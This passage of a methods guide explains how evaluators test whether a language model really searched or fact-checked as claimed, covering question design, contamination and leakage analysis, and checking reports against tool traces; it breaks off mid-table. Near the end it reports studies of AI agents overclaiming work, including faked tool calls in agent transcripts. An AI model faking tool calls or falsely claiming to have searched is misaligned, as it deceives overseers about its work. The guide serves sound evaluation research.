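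The evaluator should then check every question in closed-book runs, because a model can sometimes answer a question about a new event from old knowledge. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, gave GPT-4o-mini 240 false claims about events after its October 2023 cutoff and asked what it knew about each. It reported no reliable factual basis for 108 of them and relevant general knowledge for 122. On a seven-point scale of believability, it rated true claims 1.27 points above the false ones for which it reported general knowledge, but only 0.28 points above those for which it reported no basis.

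Guo and colleagues relied on the model's own account of what it knew, which Qian's results give reason to distrust. Making the model answer the questions is safer. The evaluator should ask each question in a new conversation, with no option to abstain, repeat it several times, and drop it if the model keeps getting it right.

Dropping the questions a model answers correctly can make its guess rate look too low. A model that knows nothing will get about 15 of 60 four-option questions right by luck in a single run. If the evaluator removes those 15, the guess rate on the remaining 45 looks like zero, but the model could still guess about a quarter of them correctly in the next run. The evaluator therefore needs to measure the guess rate, g, again with new runs after choosing the final questions. These runs should use the same rule on abstentions as the free runs, even though the screening runs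 did not allow abstentions.

Finally, the evaluator should record which model answered and how it was run. Li and colleagues give the model's identifier, the version of the software they used to access it and the dates they ran the questions. Qian and colleagues left out one model because they couldn't verify which version they were getting. The record should also list the available tools, the full prompt and any reasoning settings. For a downloaded model, it should include the numerical precision, since Jia found that changing the precision of the same model could alter one of the main measurements. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of models that verify citations, labels each cutoff as disclosed by the developer or inferred, so that readers can see which dates are estimates.

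## Writing questions that a plausible guess will miss

An event long after a model's cutoff can still turn out as expected. For example, Microsoft ended support for Windows 10 on the date it had announced, so o4-mini could give the date without any recent information. Closed-book runs catch many such questions, but an evaluator who knows the common types of predictable events can avoid writing questions about them.

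### How old knowledge answers new questions

Many events are scheduled before they happen. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, asked a version of GPT-4o when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping in 2023. The model, whose cutoff OpenAI gives as October 2023, replied that there was no public record of a meeting. When they added a line saying its cutoff was November, it correctly answered November 15. The training data may have included some later news, but Paleka and colleagues accept that the model could have guessed the date, since the press was already discussing a November visit in October.

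Questions about incumbents and favorites are also easy to guess, because most people who hold a post this month will still hold it next month. *LiveNewsBench* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2026) finds this fault in two older tests, FreshQA and SealQA. Both keep the same questions and update the answers, but the answers tend to change slowly and predictably, so strong models can answer many of the questions without searching.

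Answer options also help a guesser. A model that can rule out two of four options will be right half the time by guessing between the other two. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes a way to generate short-answer questions from news articles. The model has to answer in its own words instead of choosing from a list, though such answers take more work to grade.

The wording of a question can also reveal the answer. In 2021, it was reasonable to ask whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A model that has the test date, say 2025, can infer that the answer is no, because she would have turned 100 in 2026 and nobody could have confirmed a yes before then. Paleka and colleagues found this kind of flaw in at least 3.8 percent of one set of forecasting questions and at least 10 percent of another. They recommend using a question only if every possible outcome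 could already have been confirmed when the test is run.

Questions written from news stories often contain too much detail. One example from Paleka and colleagues is whether someone would discover a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street within a few days in November 2024. Nobody would ask that without having read the story. Even simple classifiers were right more than 80 percent of the time on yes/no questions from the same set.

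### New claims about old facts

On December 25, 2025, a claim circulated that an English town had canceled its New Year's Eve fireworks so a walrus could sleep. The claim was new, but the cancellation happened in Scarborough in 2022. Another claim that autumn was that Barron Trump had announced a 2028 Senate run. A model can reject this by combining two old facts: he was born in 2006, and senators must be at least 30.

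Both claims come from He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?*, who measured how common such cases are. They collected 901 claims that professional fact-checkers had reviewed in the last three months of 2025, leaving out claims whose wording revealed the verdict, such as "a fake video." They then tested six models on each claim in three steps:

1. The model wrote a fact-checking article about the claim from memory.
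2. GPT-4o-mini extracted the pieces of evidence from that article and from the one the human fact-checkers had published.
3. A program paired the two sets of evidence to get the best overall match, added up the similarity of the pairs and divided by the number of pieces in the human article.

If the human article had four pieces of evidence and their best matches scored 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2, the claim would score 0.6. He and colleagues measured similarity in three ways, one based on shared words and two on meaning. They called a claim "potentially contaminated" if it passed 0.25 on the shared-words measure and 0.6 on both meaning measures.

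The share of claims that met this standard ranged from 17.09 percent for GPT-5.2 to 29.30 percent for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. Qwen's developer doesn't state a cutoff, so that model may have been trained on some of the news. GPT-4o-mini can't have been if its stated cutoff of October 2023 is even roughly right, yet its figure was 22.97 percent. Old facts probably explain most of the overlap.

These percentages are rough. The meaning-based thresholds agreed with human judgments on only 75.6 and 82.2 percent of a sample of 180 claims. The average claim scored between 0.53 and 0.60 on those measures, so a slightly different threshold could change the totals considerably.

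He and colleagues next had each model check the claims with web search, and compared its scores on contaminated and uncontaminated claims. Their main measure was macro-F1. For each possible verdict (supported, refuted or not enough evidence), precision is the share of claims given that verdict that deserved it, and recall is the share of claims deserving it that received it. F1 combines the two:

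F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of the three F1 scores, so a rare verdict counts as much as a common one. This matters because most claims that fact-checkers review are false. In a stricter set of 154 claims that were uncontaminated for all six models, the correct verdict was "refuted" for 105. A program that always answered "refuted" would have 68 percent accuracy on that set but a macro-F1 of only 27 percent. None of the six models reached 68 percent accuracy, even with search, so ranking by accuracy alone would put that program above all of them.

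Every model had a higher macro-F1 on the contaminated claims. Gemini 3.0 Flash had the largest gap, at 11.34 points. It scored best on the contaminated claims but fell behind GPT-5.2 and two other models on the rest. The gaps for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 were small enough that they could be due to chance.

He and colleagues attribute the gaps to contamination. The two groups of claims came from the same months and had similar topics and style, which supports that explanation. But a fact that has been on the web for years is easier to look up as well as to remember, so easier searches may account for some of the gaps.

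The share of such claims also depends heavily on the subject. Guo and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini about 800 false claims on eight post-cutoff events. The model reported no reliable basis for judging 55 to 63 percent of the claims about the Paris Olympics and three other events, but only 17 percent of those about the 2024 World Economic Forum. Conspiracy theories about the forum predate the model's cutoff, so it could reject new versions without knowing what happened at the meeting.

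Evaluators can screen out guessable questions by asking what someone would need to know to answer them. *OKBench* (2025), which generates questions from each day's news, tells its human reviewers to reject any that someone could answer from common sense or an older fact.

### Choosing questions by date alone

Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) show in *LUMOS* how often models can still guess the answer when questions are chosen only by date. They tested OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data, on events after March 25, 2025. Some questions came from RealTime QA, a collection of news quizzes, and others from Wikipedia articles on recent and ongoing events. Each question had four options, so random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. The table gives accuracy without search or worked examples for the smallest model (7 billion parameters) and the largest (32 billion).

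| Questions | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| RealTime QA, chosen by date | 24.59% | 41.78% |
| Current events, chosen by date | 47.51% | 60.52% |
| RealTime QA, after filtering | 33.88% | 43.64% |
| Current events, after filtering | 32.92% | 43.81% |

Under the same date rule, the rate of correct guesses ranged from chance to 60.52 percent. The current-events questions were easier, possibly because an ongoing war or trial has a history from before the cutoff. The larger model also guessed better on both sets.

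Ye and colleagues filtered the questions by removing the answer options and asking three OLMo 2 models each question 11 times. They dropped a question if any of the 33 answers was right. The models still got 33 to 44 percent of the remaining questions right once they could see the options, and the smallest model's score on RealTime QA rose after the filtering. Failing an open question is therefore weak evidence of how a model will do when it can choose from a list.

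Filtering this way also introduces selection bias, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge. The remaining questions are those these models get wrong, which are likely to include more upsets and obscure details than the news as a whole. They will also include any question whose recorded answer is wrong, since a model can match that answer only by making the same mistake.

For example, suppose the answer to 80 of 100 yes/no questions is no, and a model always guesses no. If the evaluator drops every question the model gets right, the answer to all 20 remaining questions is yes. The model now scores zero without searching, so the test looks impossible to guess, but a model that always answers yes would get full marks.

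It is better to reject questions under written rules before any model has answered them, and to use closed-book runs mainly to measure the guess rate. An evaluator who still drops the questions a model keeps getting right should report how many were dropped. The estimate of how often the model searched will then apply only to the remaining questions. Ye and colleagues publish results for both the filtered and unfiltered sets, so readers can see how much the filter changed the results.

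### How people wrote the LiveBrowseComp questions

*LiveBrowseComp* is a good example because it checks for old knowledge at several stages. Its 335 questions depend on facts published in the 90 days before the researchers built the test. The facts come from six sources with dated records, covering world news, films and television, video games, software security flaws, sports and earthquakes.

The researchers first discarded any event whose main facts were available more than 90 days earlier. They then removed famous events, which developers may add to a model soon after they happen. For news, a language model rated each article on its audience size, the fame of the people or organizations in it, and its effect on society. The researchers kept only the articles in the middle of the scale, about 1,000 of 459,000. Most of those below that range were junk, and those above it were headlines with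 answers that were too easy to guess. Films scored as obscure if they had few votes and no box-office revenue. In sports, the researchers favored events other than football, because football dominated the data and would have made the questions too predictable.

The next filter removed facts that might change during the 90 days, such as a film's total earnings or a team's place in the standings. Annotators then researched the remaining events and wrote questions with a single short answer. Each question needed at least one clue from the past 90 days. The annotators saved every page they used so that reviewers could retrace their steps.

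For each recent page, reviewers then searched for an earlier page that would support the same clue. One question asked for the title of an eight-minute film released in March 2026, so they looked for its title and subject on pages from before January. If they found earlier pages to replace all the recent ones behind a question, they dropped the question.

Reviewers also checked that no other answer fit. Four models with search tools each tried the question eight times, and the reviewers compared every answer with all the clues. Three people did each check independently, and a fourth reviewed their work.

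No model got more than 2 percent of the finished questions right without tools. Still, the procedure has two weaknesses for testing whether a model searched. The answer can be old, because only one clue has to be recent, and it can be easy to guess. One question leads from a 2026 security flaw to an earlier flaw in an email marketing tool and asks for the year of the earlier one, 2020. A model could guess that by trying a recent year.

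The search for older pages also depends on their dates being accurate. Paleka and colleagues limited a search for Nihon Hidankyo, the group that won the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, to January through September 2024. The prize was announced in October, but the search returned a page dated January that mentioned it. A reviewer who trusted that date would discard a good question, which does little harm. Missing a real older page is worse, because it lets a guessable question through. Because search engine dates can be wrong, *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* instead takes articles from CCNews, a public archive that stores a fixed copy of the news each month.

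### Letting models write the questions

*LiveBrowseComp* relies on paid annotators and is hard to scale. *EvoBrowseComp* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) automated the work and produced 400 questions in English and 400 in Chinese. It used three agents, all running DeepSeek-V3.2. The first searches the web and writes a question that combines facts from before and after January 1, 2026. The second checks the new facts against other sources and removes old facts that are too well known. The third maps how the clues lead to the answer and looks for shortcuts that would let a model skip some clues. The agents revise each question at least five times.

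*EvoBrowseComp* requires the final answer to rest on a new fact, which is a stricter rule than *LiveBrowseComp*'s. Even so, Claude Opus 4.8, the best model without tools, got 9.0 percent of the English questions and 14.0 percent of the Chinese ones right. It was not tested on *LiveBrowseComp*, but four other models were tested on both. Without tools, three of them got at most 3.5 percent right on *EvoBrowseComp*. The fourth, DeepSeek-V3.2, got 6.3 percent of the English questions and 10.3 percent of the Chinese ones right, compared with less than 2 percent on *LiveBrowseComp*. Some of *EvoBrowseComp*'s automatically generated questions may therefore be easier to guess, possibly because its check for well-known facts covers only old facts. Some models may also have trained on text from early 2026.

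Wang and colleagues also used a rule that would be a mistake in a test for guessing. They had six models with search tools answer each question three times, and they dropped the question if more than 80 percent of the answers were the same wrong one, in case it had two valid answers. But that wrong answer may be the most plausible guess, which would make the question especially useful. An evaluator should check the answer by hand and keep the question if the answer really is wrong.

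Automatically written questions still need human review. When two of the researchers checked 400 of the *EvoBrowseComp* questions, 12.2 percent failed at least one check. In Zhang and colleagues' *LiveNewsBench*, GPT-5.1 writes questions from groups of news articles and then checks them, but a person still rejected about 15 percent of those that passed. A release of more than 1,000 questions costs about $700 to build, so an evaluator who needs 60 questions can afford to draft several times that many and read them all.

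### From a draft to a usable question

Suppose an evaluator is testing GPT-6 Astra with events from early October 2026 onward. In the invented town of Eastmere, Mayor Ruiz lost an election on November 24 to a challenger, Lindqvist.

A first draft of the question might be "Did Mayor Ruiz lose the election in Eastmere?" This has only two possible answers, and asking about a loss hints that there was one. "Who defeated Mayor Ruiz?" can't be answered with yes or no, but it reveals that Ruiz lost. A model that had read about a leading challenger before its cutoff could guess that person's name.

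A better version is "Who won the mayoral election held in Eastmere on November 24, 2026?" The wording is neutral, and a model relying on its prior will probably name Ruiz. Asking who won is also safer than asking who the mayor is, because the winner may not take office until later. The evaluator should wait for the official result in case of a recount.

Next, the evaluator looks for older pages that could give the answer away. If a September poll had put Lindqvist ahead, the question would be poor. But Lindqvist entered the race only in late October, when another candidate withdrew, so nothing from before the cutoff points to the result.

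Before running the test, the evaluator writes down the right answer, Lindqvist, and the wrong answer a guessing model is most likely to give, Ruiz. The evaluator then checks that prediction with closed-book runs and keeps it if the model names Ruiz most of the time. If the wrong answers are scattered, the question can still be scored as right or wrong, but no particular answer will identify a guess. The prediction has to be final before the free runs begin, because almost any wrong answer can look like a natural guess afterward.

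Kale's questions about posts that had changed hands work this way because the obvious guess, the previous holder, is wrong. To show why this is useful, the table below keeps the earlier invented rates of 2 percent right without a search and 55 percent with one, and divides the other answers into two groups.

| Answer | Without a search | With a search |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 2% | 55% |
| The predicted wrong answer | 70% | 10% |
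| Another wrong answer, or an abstention | 28% | 35% |

Wrong answers as a group are only about twice as likely after a guess as after a search, but the predicted wrong answer is seven times as likely. An evaluator who started at even odds should be about 88 percent sure that a model giving the predicted answer had guessed, compared with 69 percent if they knew only that the answer was wrong. The other wrong answers, counted separately, are slightly more likely after a search.

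The 10 percent allows for searches that return old pages and for models that find the news but still answer Ruiz. Giving the predicted answer therefore doesn't prove that a model skipped the search, so the evaluator still has to check the trace.

### Making sure the answer can be found

The steps that make a question hard to guess can also make it hard to answer honestly. If only one local website reported the Eastmere result, a model might search properly and find nothing. Evaluators should therefore have people try to answer the questions before using them.

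Both of the harder tests had people try the questions. *LiveBrowseComp* had them work for at least two hours before giving up, and they solved 31 percent. People solved 30 percent on BrowseComp, an older test of the same kind, which suggests that using recent facts did not make the questions harder for people. On *EvoBrowseComp*, people solved 22 percent within two hours.

Those rates suit a test of search skill, but they are too low for a test of whether a model searched at all. Suppose enforced searches succeeded only 22 percent of the time, with a guess rate of 2 percent and the same true share of searches as in the earlier example. With 60 questions, the margin on the estimate would be about ±0.44, up from ±0.23. Returning to ±0.23 would take more than 200 questions.

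*LiveBrowseComp* dropped any question that one of three people could solve within 30 minutes. An evaluator checking claims about searches should instead keep questions that most people can answer quickly. One reasonable rule is to give each question to three people who haven't seen it and keep it if at least two find the answer within ten minutes.

People and models may use different search engines, though, so a page that people find easily may be missing from the model's results. If the model keeps failing in enforced runs on a question that people find easy, the evaluator should check whether the model's search tool can return the page.

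## Choosing a fair comparison between old and new events

The simplest design is to compare the model's scores on events from before and after its cutoff, but the difference does not always show whether the model relied on memory. When a model does much worse on the new events, people usually conclude that it answered the old ones from memory, whatever procedure it claimed to follow. Scores can also drop after the cutoff for reasons unrelated to memory, and they can stay level even when the source material was in the training data.

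### Where the design comes from

Researchers use this comparison mainly to detect contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in the training data. In *LiveCodeBench*, Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) collected 511 programming problems from contests held between May 2023 and May 2024 and recorded each contest's date. One DeepSeek model solved about 60 percent of the May 2023 problems from the contest site LeetCode but almost none of those from September, the month DeepSeek released its models. GPT-4o's scores on LeetCode problems also fell around its stated cutoff in late 2023.

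Contamination from LeetCode is the most likely explanation for the drops. If LeetCode's contests had become harder, other models' scores would probably have fallen too, but several models, including GPT-4 Turbo and the Claude 3 family, had no comparable drop on the same problems. Scores on a second site, AtCoder, were also fairly stable from month to month.

*Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023) tested a more specific prediction. If a model remembers solutions, it should do better on problems that appear more often on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, but only if those problems predate its cutoff. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo showed this pattern on problems from two other sites. Both models solved fewer of the harder problems before and after the cutoff, so difficulty alone doesn't explain why a problem's frequency on GitHub was linked to their success only before it.

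### A drop without memory

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, tried the before-and-after comparison on events the models should not have been able to recall from training. They asked each model for probabilities on yes/no questions from ForecastBench, a regularly updated forecasting test. They graded the answers with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.7 for an event that happened scores 0.3², or 0.09.

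To account for how hard each question was, they compared each model with the crowd on the forecasting site the question came from. If the crowd's forecast for the same event was 0.6, the crowd scored 0.16, so the model's score of 0.09 was better by 0.07.

One study tested five leading models, each only on questions whose outcomes became known at least 30 days after its stated cutoff. It then split each model's questions into an earlier and a later half. Four models did better on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061. An auditor who mistook the midpoint for the cutoff would have concluded that all four had memorized the earlier answers.

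The exception was MiniMax-M3, which had the latest cutoff and so the shortest period to test. When Zhang and Stadie limited all five models to that period, March to July 2026, every gap shrank to between 0.001 and 0.017, and none was clearly different from zero. The original gaps seem to have depended on how much time the questions covered.

They also take this as a sign that the stated cutoffs are accurate, but the evidence for that is weaker. If a model's training data ran two months past a stated December cutoff, its gap would also shrink once the test began in March. Some of the models may therefore have been trained on data from after their stated cutoffs, though it would be a coincidence if this explained all four gaps.

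Zhang and Stadie attribute the gaps to the recency effect, a model's legitimate advantage on events close to its cutoff. Training data that runs through June includes who led each party then and what the polls showed. That helps the model forecast a vote in July, but a year later the leaders may have changed. Its forecasts get worse for later events because its background information is out of date, even if its training data included none of the outcomes.

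### Why scores alone can't separate recency from leakage

Zhang and Stadie prove that no analysis of the scores alone can measure how much a model benefited from leakage, which here means that information about outcomes reached it through its training data. The argument has four steps:

1. The error an evaluator observes on old events is the model's leak-free error minus the amount leakage removed. The leak-free error is what the model would have scored using only legitimate knowledge.
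2. On new events there is no leakage, so the observed error is the leak-free error.
3. To find the leakage on old events, the evaluator needs the leak-free error on those events. The new events would supply it only if that error stayed the same over time.
4. The recency effect means that it may change, and the scores don't reveal by how much.

Suppose a model's average Brier score on old events is 0.14. Without leakage, its score might still be 0.14, or it might be 0.20, in which case leakage lowered its score by 0.06. A Brier score can't exceed 1, so the benefit from leakage could be anything from 0 to 0.86. Asking more questions would make the 0.14 estimate more precise but wouldn't narrow that range.

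The top of the range is unrealistic, since a leak-free score of 1 would require the model to be certain and wrong every time. An evaluator could reasonably assume that the model would do at least as well as always answering 0.5, which scores 0.25. That would limit the benefit to 0.11. But this limit depends on an assumption about the model's ability that the scores can't confirm.

A model may have relied on memory even if its scores don't change at the cutoff. The old events might have been harder for the model than the new ones, and its memory of them might have made up the difference.

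### Why a partial memory helps so much

A model doesn't need to remember an outcome clearly to benefit from it. Zhang and Stadie assume that leaked information moves a forecast part of the way toward the truth:

P = (1 − w)H + wY

Here P is the forecast the model gives, H is its leak-free forecast and Y is the outcome, 0 or 1. The weight w is 0 if the model uses none of the leaked signal and 1 if it simply repeats the outcome. The remaining error is P − Y = (1 − w)(H − Y), so the Brier score falls to (1 − w)² times its leak-free value. The share of the error removed is

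1 − (1 − w)² = w(2 − w)

A model that uses half the leaked signal (w = 0.5) removes 0.5 × 1.5, or 75 percent, of its Brier score. For example, if the leak-free forecast is 0.4 and the event happens, the Brier score is 0.36. Moving halfway to the truth raises the forecast to 0.7 and lowers the score by 0.27, to 0.09. With w = 0.3, the model would remove 51 percent of the score.

The formula also implies that leakage matters most for surprising outcomes. If the leak-free forecast had been 0.9, the score would have been 0.01, so leakage could have improved it by at most 0.01.

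To test this, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of a Qwen3.5 model on the same general text plus invented news articles about 988 forecasting questions. The first copy's articles included the real outcomes, and the second copy's left them out. One article per question improved the first copy's Brier score by about 0.01 relative to the second copy's, and 64 repetitions improved it by 0.063. At 64 repetitions, the gain was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions and 0.128 on the hardest fifth. The formula predicted a larger gain on the hardest questions, because it uses the same w for every question and the model made less use of the articles on those questions.

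The 75 percent figure doesn't apply to answers scored as right or wrong. If a model would solve a problem with probability p₀ without leakage, and reproduces a memorized solution with probability w, leakage raises its success rate by w(1 − p₀), so halving w halves the gain.

### Looking for a jump at the cutoff

The scores alone can't separate recency from leakage, so the evaluator needs other information, such as the cutoff date. The model's background knowledge goes out of date gradually, but its memory of outcomes should stop at the cutoff, so a sudden rise in error at that date points to leakage. Economists call this method regression discontinuity and use it to study rules with sharp limits, such as a minimum test score for a scholarship.

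The evaluator compares questions resolved shortly before the cutoff with questions resolved shortly after it, say within 90 days on either side. The method depends on three assumptions:

- The cutoff date is right to within about a month.
- The model's leak-free ability doesn't change suddenly at that date.
- The type and difficulty of the questions don't change suddenly there either.

The date is often the weakest of these. GPT-5.6 Sol's knowledge faded over several months, so it has no sharp cutoff to look for. Even a sharp cutoff can produce too small a jump. When the developer collected the data, the web may have contained little about events from the last few weeks before it, and some outcomes after the cutoff may have been nearly certain beforehand. A missing jump is therefore weak evidence that there was no leakage. The method also measures leakage only near the cutoff, and a model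 may remember older events better.

Zhang and Stadie tried the method on their two Qwen copies. The jump was 0.052 for the copy that had read the outcomes and 0.012 for the other. The larger jump was about twice the real benefit, which averaged 0.024 per question. Most of the outcomes in the articles were "no," so the copy that had read them learned to favor "no" in general. This did little harm on old questions but made its answers worse on new ones, where "yes" was more often right. A jump can therefore reflect worse answers to new questions as well as better answers to old ones.

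They then looked for jumps in models that companies had released. To allow for harder contests, they subtracted the change in newer models. After this adjustment, GPT-4o's success rate on the LiveCodeBench problems fell by 9.0 percentage points at its own cutoff, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell by 9.5 at its own. Neither model had a statistically clear jump at any of five other dates. Claude's result became uncertain after a further adjustment for difficulty.

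GPT-5.5 showed the clearest sign of leakage on the forecasting questions. Zhang and Stadie compared its answers with forecasts that two related models, GPT-5-Mini and GPT-5.1, had submitted before the outcomes were known. GPT-5.5's advantage dropped by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff. But only 60 of the questions came from before that date, and the same method found changes of up to 0.048 at dates with no cutoff. When they compared GPT-5.5 with two other companies' models, the drop was 0.034 and could have been due to chance. Those models may have remembered some of the same outcomes, which would make the drop look smaller. The results suggest some leakage but don't give a reliable figure for it.

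### Comparing with a model that can't know the answers

A second model that has not seen the outcomes of either the old or the new events can also serve as a control. The change in its score between the two periods estimates how much the target's score would have changed without leakage. Subtracting the control's change from the target's is called difference-in-differences.

In an invented example, the target model's knowledge ends in June 2026 and the control model's in June 2025. The old events are from early 2026 and the new ones are from autumn 2026. The table gives both models' Brier scores.

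| Model | Old events | New events | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.14 | 0.22 | +0.08 |
| Control | 0.19 | 0.24 | +0.05 |

The target's error rose by 0.08. The control's error rose by 0.05, even though the control can't have memorized any of the outcomes. The difference, 0.03, is the estimated inflation of the target's old score, so its corrected score on old events is 0.17. An evaluator who ignored the control would have attributed the full 0.08 to memory.

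The control doesn't have to be as good as the target, because a constant difference between them cancels out, but the passage of time has to affect both models' forecasts in the same way. If a weak control forecasts so badly that recent background knowledge hardly helps it, its error might rise by only 0.01, and the estimated inflation would be 0.07. Zhang and Stadie demonstrated this with a Qwen3.5 model, for which they estimated inflation of 0.020 with GPT-5 as the control and 0.055 with the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, though neither estimate was clearly different from zero.

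A control that meets both requirements is hard to find. A clean control needs an earlier cutoff than the target, so its background knowledge is already out of date when the old events take place. Its performance may then drop less than the target's between the old events and the new ones. It helps if the control comes from the same generation as the target, and if its cutoff falls only shortly before the old events.

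An evaluator can partly check the match using events that are new to both models. Suppose the target's advantage over the control shrinks by 0.005 a month on such events, and the old and new sets are six months apart on average. If the trend was the same earlier, it would produce a difference of 0.03 without any leakage, as large as the whole estimate in the example. If the target's advantage grew instead, the method would underestimate the leakage. For GPT-5.5, Zhang and Stadie measured a trend of only −0.0015 a month, and correcting for it reduced the jump from 0.078 to 0.074.

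They also chose their control before looking at the results, by comparing GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with the target on events new to all three and picking the closer match. An evaluator who tries several controls before choosing one can end up picking the one that gives the expected answer. It's better to name the main control in advance and report the others as a check.

Even with a well-chosen control, the comparison needs many questions. If the difference between the two models' Brier scores has a standard deviation of 0.2 from one question to the next, 60 questions in each period would give a margin of error of about ±0.07, so the estimate of 0.03 would be compatible with no leakage. Reducing the margin to ±0.03 would take about 340 questions in each period. After adjusting for GPT-5's change, Zhang and Stadie found no significant inflation in any of five models, but the smallest effect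 their test could reliably detect ranged from 0.046 to 0.098, depending on the model.

A badly matched control can also give an implausible result. On the LiveCodeBench problems, the method estimated that leakage had lowered GPT-5's success rate by 11.9 percentage points. Zhang and Stadie give a likelier explanation, that the control models improved more than GPT-5 on the later problems. An estimate well below zero is a reason to check the control.

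### No drop despite contamination

Scores may also stay level when a model has trained on the source of the questions. Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Test of Time*, using mathematics and physics papers from arXiv, a public research archive that developers commonly use as training data. OpenAI's o4-mini turned theorems from 26 months of papers into 1,643 questions, each with one definite answer that took several steps to work out. Eight models with cutoffs within that period answered the questions.

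On average, the models did slightly better on questions from papers published after their cutoffs. The researchers then made fill-in-the-blank questions by removing terms from the abstracts of the same papers, and most scores fell after the cutoff. They also tried questions based on Wikipedia's daily news summaries, in their original wording and after o4-mini had rewritten them. The table gives the change in accuracy after the cutoff, in percentage points.

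| Questions | Models | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Generated from theorems | Eight models, on average | +2.19 |
| Blanks in abstracts, 400 of the same papers | o4-mini; Gemini 2.0 Flash; Llama 4 Scout | −0.70; −2.30; −1.50 |
| Blanks in abstracts, papers from an earlier test | GPT-4o-mini; Llama 3.1 405B; Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −3.83; −5.25; −3.54 |
| News, original wording | GPT-3.5 Turbo; GPT-4; GPT-4o-mini | −2.65; −1.04; −7.59 |
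| News, rewritten | GPT-3.5 Turbo; GPT-4; GPT-4o-mini | −0.62; +2.81; −4.99 |

The drops on the 400 papers are small. Each model filled in about 2,000 blanks, five per paper, so chance alone could produce a difference of around four points either way. The results on the earlier papers are more convincing because all three models' scores fell by more than three points.

Zhang and colleagues also had o4-mini rewrite 400 LiveCodeBench problems, changing the names, settings and test values but keeping the solution method. For example, a problem about finding two numbers in an array that add up to a target became one about finding two weights with a given total. On the rewritten problems, GPT-4 and GPT-4o no longer did clearly worse after their cutoffs, although they could still have read the original versions of the earlier problems and their solutions in training.

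The researchers suggest that models fail to connect a rewritten question with the text they learned from. They tested this on OLMo 2 with 40 papers known to be in its public training data, using influence functions, which estimate how much each training document affected an answer. The source paper ranked first among 10,000 documents for 77.5 percent of the fill-in-the-blank questions but only 17.5 percent of the generated ones.

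A level score in such a case has two possible explanations. The model may have trained on the paper without gaining anything from it on this question, in which case the score is fair. Or it may have gained something, but another change concealed the gain. The average rise of 2.19 points is some evidence for the second explanation, because training on a paper shouldn't make its questions harder. Zhang and colleagues suggest that later papers may have led to easier questions, which could have hidden a drop. They don't claim that a level score rules out contamination.

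Rewriting the questions doesn't remove a model's memory of facts either. GPT-4o-mini still did 4.99 points worse on rewritten news questions from after its cutoff than on those from before it. A model that remembers who won an election can name the winner however the question is worded.

Averaging scores across several years can also hide a drop. In *InteractBench*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2026) checked six models for contamination on programming problems from different years. For each year, they averaged the scores on all problems released from that year onward, and found no sudden change. But because each average includes several years of problems, a sharp drop at one date would look like a gradual decline. Plotting each period separately would avoid this.

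### Confounds and controls

Any difference between old and new events, other than the model's memory of them, can distort the comparison. The table lists the main confounds and a control for each.

| Confound | How it can mislead | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | Questions from one period may be harder for every model | Give all the questions to models that know neither set of events, and compare questions of similar difficulty |
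| Recency | Background knowledge goes out of date, so scores fall without leakage | Use a control model that reacts to time in the same way, or look for a jump at a known cutoff |
| Question form | Rewriting can hide memory of a source, and copied wording can bring it out | Write old and new questions in the same way, and try more than one form |
| Search coverage | Old events usually have more pages about them, so searches succeed more often | Measure the success of enforced searches separately for each period |
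| Refusal habits | A model may decline more questions about recent dates | Require an answer in both periods, or count abstentions the same way in both and report them separately |

Search coverage is a serious problem when testing a model's claim that it searched, though it hardly matters in contamination studies, which usually turn search off. Suppose a model says it searched for every answer and gets 80 percent of the old questions right but 55 percent of the new ones. It may have answered some of the old questions from memory, or it may have searched every time and found less about the new events. If the model also gets only 55 percent of the new questions right when it is forced to search, the lower score is no reason to doubt its claim.

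Refusals can produce a similar drop. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 old questions and 40 of 100 new ones, and 60 percent of its answers are right in both periods. Its overall score falls from 54 to 24 percent. A change this large is realistic, since Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate rose by nearly 50 percentage points for events after December 2024.

To test whether a model searched or checked facts as it claimed, an evaluator can avoid most of these problems by using only new events and asking the same model the same questions with and without search. The difficulty, the age of the events and the wording are then identical in both runs. Coverage still affects how often a search succeeds, and the model may refuse more often without search, so the last two controls in the table are still necessary. Old events are harder to avoid when a model claims to have set its knowledge aside, because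 that test needs events the model already knows about.

The formula for partial memory also matters for tests that use only new events. It implies that leakage helps most on questions with surprising answers, which are also the best questions for exposing a guess. If the model's real cutoff is a few months later than the evaluator thinks, the model could remember just enough to answer these questions correctly without searching, and the evaluator would wrongly conclude that it had searched. This is another reason to repeat the closed-book runs on the final questions, in the exact wording the test will use.

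## Comparing the model's report with the record of its actions

An evaluator who has the trace can check it to see whether a model searched, and does not have to infer this from right and wrong answers. If the trace is complete and contains no search, the claim "I searched" is false.

The software that runs the tools should write the trace, because a model can fake one. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) cites an investigation by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, which found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 agent transcripts. Traces can also have gaps. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) records a coding agent's actions with hooks, small programs that run at set moments, such as before and after a tool call. Because hooks may miss some calls, it treats the full session transcript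 as the authoritative record. Before a test, an evaluator can have the model run a few known searches and check that they all appear in the trace.

### Splitting a report into claims

A final report usually contains several claims, some of which may be false. Suppose a model answers the Eastmere question with "I searched for the result and checked the county's official count, which confirms that Lindqvist won. I did not use social media."

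| Claim | Kind | What the trace should contain |
|---|---|---|
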